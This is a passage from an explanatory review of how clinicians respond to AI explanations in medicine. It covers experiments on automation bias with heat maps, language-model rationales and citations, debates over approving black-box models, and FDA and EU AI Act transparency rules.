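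The researchers also measured how quickly physicians' diagnoses came to match the advice, which they called simple trust. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. But physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with boxes, so they may not have realised the boxes were influencing them.

The experiment gave every group explanations, so it can't show whether either type is better than none. Radiologists also wrote the advice and drew the boxes by hand, so the results concern how physicians react to a tidy explanation rather than to the cues a real model uses.

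Other studies are more favourable. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement seems to have come from fewer false alarms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) also found that dermatologists did better with explanations than with predictions alone. But in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and the further rise to 88.5% when a saliency map was added was not significant.

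These averages cover both right and wrong advice, so an explanation could raise them just by making doctors more likely to accept good advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment in which all the advice was correct, so it could not show whether explanations help doctors catch wrong advice.

### Physicians who read a language model's rationale

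A written rationale should be easier to check than a heat map because it includes the evidence behind a recommendation. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to flawed AI advice in a 2025 trial in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI). All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

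*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the invented test by comparing the AI's rationale with the case notes.

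Physicians who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The 73.3% includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice averaged about 62% on the other three. Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

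The trial shows that trained physicians can miss errors in a visible rationale. It doesn't show that the rationale made things worse, because nobody saw the wrong diagnosis without it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from getting bad advice.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the answer from the rationale. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and they left the model's mistakes in. The table gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct.

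| Output | Model's accuracy | Gain over no help (percentage points) | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% (top choice) | 2.5 | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

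Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, so it doesn't support that conclusion. The reasoning does look better than the ranked list, but the list may have been unusually misleading. The researchers suggest that a list of five options can look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others.

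Part of the 7.2 points came from GPT-4 getting one more case in 20 right when asked to reason step by step. Among cases where the model was equally correct in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though the researchers point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the help mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). Most likely, the reasoning made radiologists somewhat more willing to accept good advice.

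The radiologists also did not seem to penalise bad reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. This did no harm in these cases, and many of the radiologists may have reached the diagnosis themselves. But if they were judging the diagnosis by the reasoning, we would expect them to follow it less often when the reasoning was wrong.

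Expertise made a large difference in an experiment on skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*). Participants received help in the form of a prediction with only a confidence level, similar images, heat maps or a language model's explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

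According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the language model's explanations affected lay people most. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the AI would have to be right more than about 62% of the time for lay people to benefit overall. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

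The physicians' steady performance with the skin model seems to conflict with the results of the Pakistani trial. The trial's planted errors may have been harder to resist than the skin model's natural mistakes, and the physicians in the two studies worked on different kinds of problems. These differing results make it hard to give a general figure for how easily a wrong rationale misleads a doctor.

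### When a citation seems to support the answer

Some medical language models cite guidelines, textbooks or case reports so doctors can check the source of a claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one such system, CORA, with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each question with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

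The team then looked at cases where a physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician initially wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| CORA wrong, physician initially right: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

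Physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The citations may not have caused all of this. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary how well the citations supported the answers, and the physicians judged that support themselves. A plausible wrong answer tends to have better-looking citations and also to persuade more physicians. A physician who is already persuaded may also rate the evidence more favorably. A stronger test would be to show the same wrong answers to different physicians, some with the citations and some without.

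### What physicians look for in a model's reasoning

Doctors might catch more errors if they looked for the right things in a rationale. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how physicians judge language models' clinical reasoning. The team wrote nine cases from different specialties and collected analyses of them from physicians and language models. Each analysis covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Eleven physicians helped develop the evaluation criteria, and 37 evaluators scored and ranked the analyses.

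The researchers argue that doctors' trust depends less on absolute correctness than on clinical validity, meaning that the output fits the way doctors work, responds to the needs of patients and clinicians, and deals with medical risks. These are sensible criteria, but an output can meet all of them and still give a wrong diagnosis.

The team combined the evaluators' scores and rankings into a measure of how capable each model seemed. Models with higher benchmark scores seemed more capable, but the gains in perceived capability got smaller as benchmark scores rose. The higher scores may reflect improvements that matter little in practice, or physicians may find it hard to tell a good model from a very good one by reading their analyses. Either way, the study measured how physicians perceive the models' reasoning, not whether they can find the mistakes in it.

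### Why a fluent rationale can lower vigilance

A language model can write an equally polished argument for a right answer and a wrong one. When a colleague hesitates or answers vaguely, it often means they are unsure, but Xu, the dermatology study's lead author, told Columbia DBMI that a model's fluency can hide its uncertainty. Xu said experts can check the explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

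The rationale also tends to fit the answer. In the step-by-step format, none of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses came with a correct explanation. Spitzer and colleagues expected this because the model writes the reasoning to lead up to the diagnosis. A reader who checks only whether the argument is coherent will therefore find little wrong with it. To catch the error, the reader has to check the patient's record or the image, and a good summary makes that seem less necessary. The faster agreement in the Johns Hopkins experiment is consistent with this, though that experiment used boxes on X-rays rather than written explanations.

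There is little direct evidence about the effect of fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. This result doesn't separate the effect of style from that of content. Testers could do so by giving physicians the same wrong argument in polished and halting versions.

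A rationale can help people catch errors when they have everything they need to check it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). These questions contain all the information needed to answer them. People who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, the highest rate of any kind of help in the study, and also agreed most often with its right ones. They still missed more than half of the errors. A clinical rationale may be harder to check because it can depend on an examination or a scan that the reader hasn't seen.

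### Designs that have helped

The most promising result comes from warning physicians about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed their first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the average of three language models' ratings.

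The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues signaled when to be suspicious, but the physicians had to find the mistake themselves. Planted errors may make this method look more effective than it is, because there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share a mistake that a researcher had inserted. They may be more likely to share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case the light could be green when it should be red.

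Physicians could also commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the dermatology study, physicians deferred to the AI more when it went first, especially when it gave a written explanation. But two other trials that Bihorac describes found no clear gain in performance when physicians went first. In one, 70 physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when they gave it, which was not a significant difference. In the other, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

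The AI's opinion can also be less independent when the physician goes first. In the trial with 70 physicians, when the AI had seen a physician's list of three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges analysed. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in 3%. A physician could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation, so Bihorac recommends that both record an impression before either sees the other's.

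Developers can also have a model withhold answers when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports that this leads to fewer errors from misplaced trust but more missed disease.

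## Should a well-tested model be approved if its reasoning cannot be checked?

Clinicians often miss a model's mistakes even when they can see its reasoning, so it matters a lot what evidence regulators and hospitals demand before anyone uses it. Some researchers would accept good test results alone, and some of them add that explanations produced after the fact are misleading. Others want only models that people can read directly, and still others want developers to test a model's reasoning as part of validation.

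### Relying on test results

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for reliability in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out his argument before disagreeing with it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why.

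On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can harm patients. In an invented example, a model with 95% sensitivity would miss 500 of 10,000 people with a cancer, while a simpler one with 92% sensitivity would miss 800. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some other benefit that makes up for the additional missed cases.

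Medical history also gives some reason to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. A regulator who judged the operation by the reasoning behind it might well have approved it.

Someone who takes this view can also defend the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, since it accurately predicted deaths under the hospital's usual care. Regulators could guard against misuse by approving such a model only for the exact task on which its developers tested it.

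Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain how doctors could be justified in trusting a model that nobody understands. Suppose a second program explains a skin cancer classifier by relating its diagnoses to the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor now has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. Durán and Jongsma instead defend "computational reliabilism", which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if it produces trustworthy ones most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence:

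- verification and validation, which compare the results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such systems
- the judgement of experts

They don't think a doctor should simply do what a reliable model suggests. If a model reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. The model's reliability justifies believing its result, but the doctor still has to decide what to do about it.

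A model can stop being reliable without anyone noticing. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It has learned to expect serious cancers in a postal district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, but the model still expects serious cancers there, so surgeons remove growths that would never have threatened anyone's health. It is hard to tell afterwards that the operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal the error, not Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence. But a tester who knew that the model used the postal district could have predicted the problem when the factory closed.

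The example also shows a weakness in the comparison with drugs. As Véliz and colleagues point out, aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed model may depend on hospital routines that change. Cinà, Röber and colleagues add in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail.

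Defenders of the drug analogy also rely on randomised trials that have shown such drugs to work. Few of the models in the studies described so far have been tested in one. The analogy is therefore a good argument for approving a black box after a successful trial, but a much weaker one for approving it because of a high AUC on stored X-rays.

### Distrusting explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also wanted approval to rest on testing. They would have developers test a model on as many different populations as possible, and show that patients do better and that the model doesn't disproportionately affect marginalised groups. But they were mainly concerned about explanations. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a problem known as the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's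 output, but not which feature of that part. The doctor is likely to assume it was the feature he or she would have looked for, and so to see agreement where there may be none.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, explain why such explanations are unreliable. Typically, a simpler model learns to imitate the original model's outputs, and its workings serve as the explanation. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the simpler model must fail to match it for some patients. They call the result "ersatz understanding". They also warn that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that investigators could waste time on a rationale that had nothing to do with the error.

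They want regulators to demand well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, to show how a model performs with its intended users. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. This amounts to a small perturbation test on the current patient's data, and it doesn't require trusting a second model.

These researchers all accept some inspection of a model's reasoning. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi has argued for aggressive audits to find bias, with explanations as one of the tools. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use explanations to form hypotheses to test, but they object to making explanations a condition of sale.

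Cinà and colleagues reply that the choice between explanation and thorough testing is a "false dichotomy", because regulators can ask for both. They agree that heat maps are hard to interpret. But if an explanation of a risk score singles out body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. Developers could also use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those doctors usually see.

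Another defence, from Holm, is that a simplified account of a model could be useful, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand real gases despite leaving out a great deal about them. However, physicists know from experiments where the gas law fails. Holm accepts that methods for explaining AI have not yet reached that standard, and the experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that saliency maps are far from it.

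### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, also writing in 2019, shared the distrust of explanations but concluded that developers should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In a passage Holm quotes, she says that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how it reaches its output. When people can read a model directly, its calculation is the explanation, so there is no need to check whether the explanation is faithful.

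A model whose reasoning can be checked needn't be less accurate. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that Rudin helped develop. It matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model also did about as well as the best alternatives. London's objection doesn't apply in these cases, because doctors give up no accuracy.

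The question is harder for images and genetic sequences. Babic and colleagues argue that a general ban on black boxes would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings. Attri-Net, the readable X-ray model, had about the same AUC as a standard network, so a ban wouldn't necessarily lose those benefits. But one model isn't enough evidence that this would work for every kind of image.

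Babic and colleagues would themselves insist on a readable model for some decisions. When a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think patients are entitled to know the rules in advance, even if a black box would predict the damage somewhat better. They would choose accuracy over readability for a program that detects irregular heart rhythms.

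Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but readable model might sometimes be better for patients' health. A diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly and acts on it, and doctors may ignore a model they can't understand. Preferring a more accurate black box could then lead to deaths. This is possible, but the experiments with clinicians don't settle it, because most of them tested black boxes with added explanations rather than models that were readable from the start.

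### Making reasoning part of validation

Other researchers want developers to test a model's reasoning as well as its accuracy. The Microsoft team that removed images from medical journal questions argued that AI should have to show robustness and sound reasoning before people trust it in health care. Jiang and colleagues developed their rubric so that testers could score written reasoning separately from the answer. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) worry that radiotherapy models may learn a particular physician's habits instead of anything biological. They recommend saliency maps, counterfactual tests and repeated expert review during development.

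Changing one cue at a time can distinguish models that get the same score in ordinary validation. Testers can make the change themselves, without waiting for it to occur at a new hospital or in a clinical trial.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers list the conditions a model is likely to meet in each task and turn each condition into a small number of tests. Their list for a program that writes reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common imaging faults, cropped images, typing errors in the request and images that aren't MRI scans. The program may refuse the task if the image quality is too low.

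A list like this would have exposed the hypothetical pneumonia model's reliance on the portable scanner, if someone had thought to include scans from both machines for patients with and without pneumonia. The list would not have required agreement on what good clinical reasoning is.

### Where the positions differ

Regulators who demanded sound reasoning would need a way to measure it, and the available measures vary a lot in quality. Graders of written rationales often disagree, and knowing the right answer can sway them. Almost all of o1-preview's responses would have met a pass mark on R-IDEA. If approval depended on such scores, developers would have an incentive to train models to write whatever graders like. Perturbation tests are a better basis for a rule because anyone can check whether changing the input changed the output. For example, a regulator could require that moving a side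 marker from one X-ray to another does not change the diagnosis.

Anyone who would rely on performance alone has to assume that testing covers the conditions in which doctors will use the model. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, and found no assessment of robustness for 31.4% of them. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from outside sites. The most common evidence, for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets, which proves little if the datasets share the same shortcut.

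These figures come from research publications, and companies may test their products more thoroughly. More testing would help, but it can't cover scanners that don't exist yet or changes in patients' circumstances that haven't happened. Knowing which cues a model uses would help a hospital decide which changes to watch for, so test results and evidence about a model's reasoning are more useful together than either is alone.

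The researchers also disagree about what doctors owe their patients. Holm accepts that validation can be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient should make together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an AI model ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects and tell her that the model is accurate, but can't explain why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient can't make an informed choice on that basis.

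Durán and Jongsma reply that the real threat to a patient's autonomy is a lack of options, which a model could avoid by listing several treatments with their risks. Véliz and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a recommendation may depend on hidden judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and the patient can't question these.

The patient needs medical reasons for the operation, which could come from clinical trials, and she needs to know what the model was designed to optimize. She probably doesn't need an account of its internal calculation. A black-box model that ranks treatments by expected survival can still come with a clear statement that it does not account for quality of life. The public may not put understanding first either. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which people were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy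 in health care than in other settings.

### What American regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets certain criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them for software that advises health professionals. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on January 29, 2026, to replace a version that was only three weeks old. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four criteria:

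1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

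The fourth criterion is the closest American rule to a requirement about reasoning. According to the CITI Program, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs and why they are relevant, and how they built and validated the algorithm. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the criterion because doctors have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The National Law Review reports that the agency will now also consider how automated the software is. Developers have long found the criterion difficult, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the disclosures that the 2022 guidance seemed to demand were virtually impossible to provide.

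This is still a disclosure rule. Developers must give a basis for each recommendation that a doctor can review, but they don't have to prove that this basis produced the recommendation. A language model whose rationale is medically sound but unfaithful might therefore meet the criterion. The criterion also determines which software can avoid the FDA's review, so a device that goes through the review doesn't have to meet it.

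The FDA's 2026 guidance relaxed the rules in one respect. An earlier FDA graphic listed risk scores for a disease among the features that made software a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance illustrates this with pairs of similar programs.

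| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA still regulates it as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Predict heart attacks and similar events | Uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker | Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, or predicts events in the next 24 hours |
| Plan treatment for cognitive impairment | Uses the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences | Also analyses PET scans |
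| Summarise a radiology report | Works from the radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |

The genetic variants example is effectively a rule about cues, since it depends on whether an input has an accepted medical meaning. But it covers only the program's inputs, and a medically relevant input can still act as a shortcut, as antibiotic orders may have done in the Epic Sepsis Model.

Image classifiers, which account for most of the well-documented shortcuts, are still regulated as medical devices. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Zhu and colleagues report that most AI products for radiotherapy on the market came through this or similar pathways. Most of these radiotherapy products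 do narrow tasks, such as outlining organs, where testers can measure performance objectively.

In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles under which users should receive information about a device's performance and, "when available", its logic. That wording allows for a device whose logic nobody can describe. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies applying to sell AI devices describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor the device after release. The FDA mainly looks for evidence of performance and has no general requirement to show which cues a model uses.

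### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of high-risk systems, which generally include medical AI that needs an outside assessment under device law. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

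These duties come closer to addressing reasoning than the American rules for devices do. A regulator could argue that a model dependent on the scanner isn't robust, or that a doctor can't properly interpret its output. But the Act doesn't prescribe a test of cue use or faithfulness, so a developer might comply by providing good performance figures and clear instructions.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers uses the Act lists individually, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not medical devices in general. It could apply to a case like the dialysis example, where Babic and colleagues also thought patients were owed more than accuracy.

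The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Reporting standards

Reporting standards affect what regulators and hospitals can learn from published studies, though they don't determine which models reach patients. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. It calls for researchers to report their data, the predictors they used, the model's performance (including in key groups of patients) and how others can obtain the full model. Readers can see how much each predictor counts in a simple risk score from its published formula, but they would have to run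 their own tests on a neural network because the checklist doesn't call for researchers to find out which cues the model uses.

TRIPOD-LLM adapted the checklist to language models in 2025. It adds reporting items such as the prompts and how people assessed the model's text, but doesn't require a test of whether a rationale is faithful.
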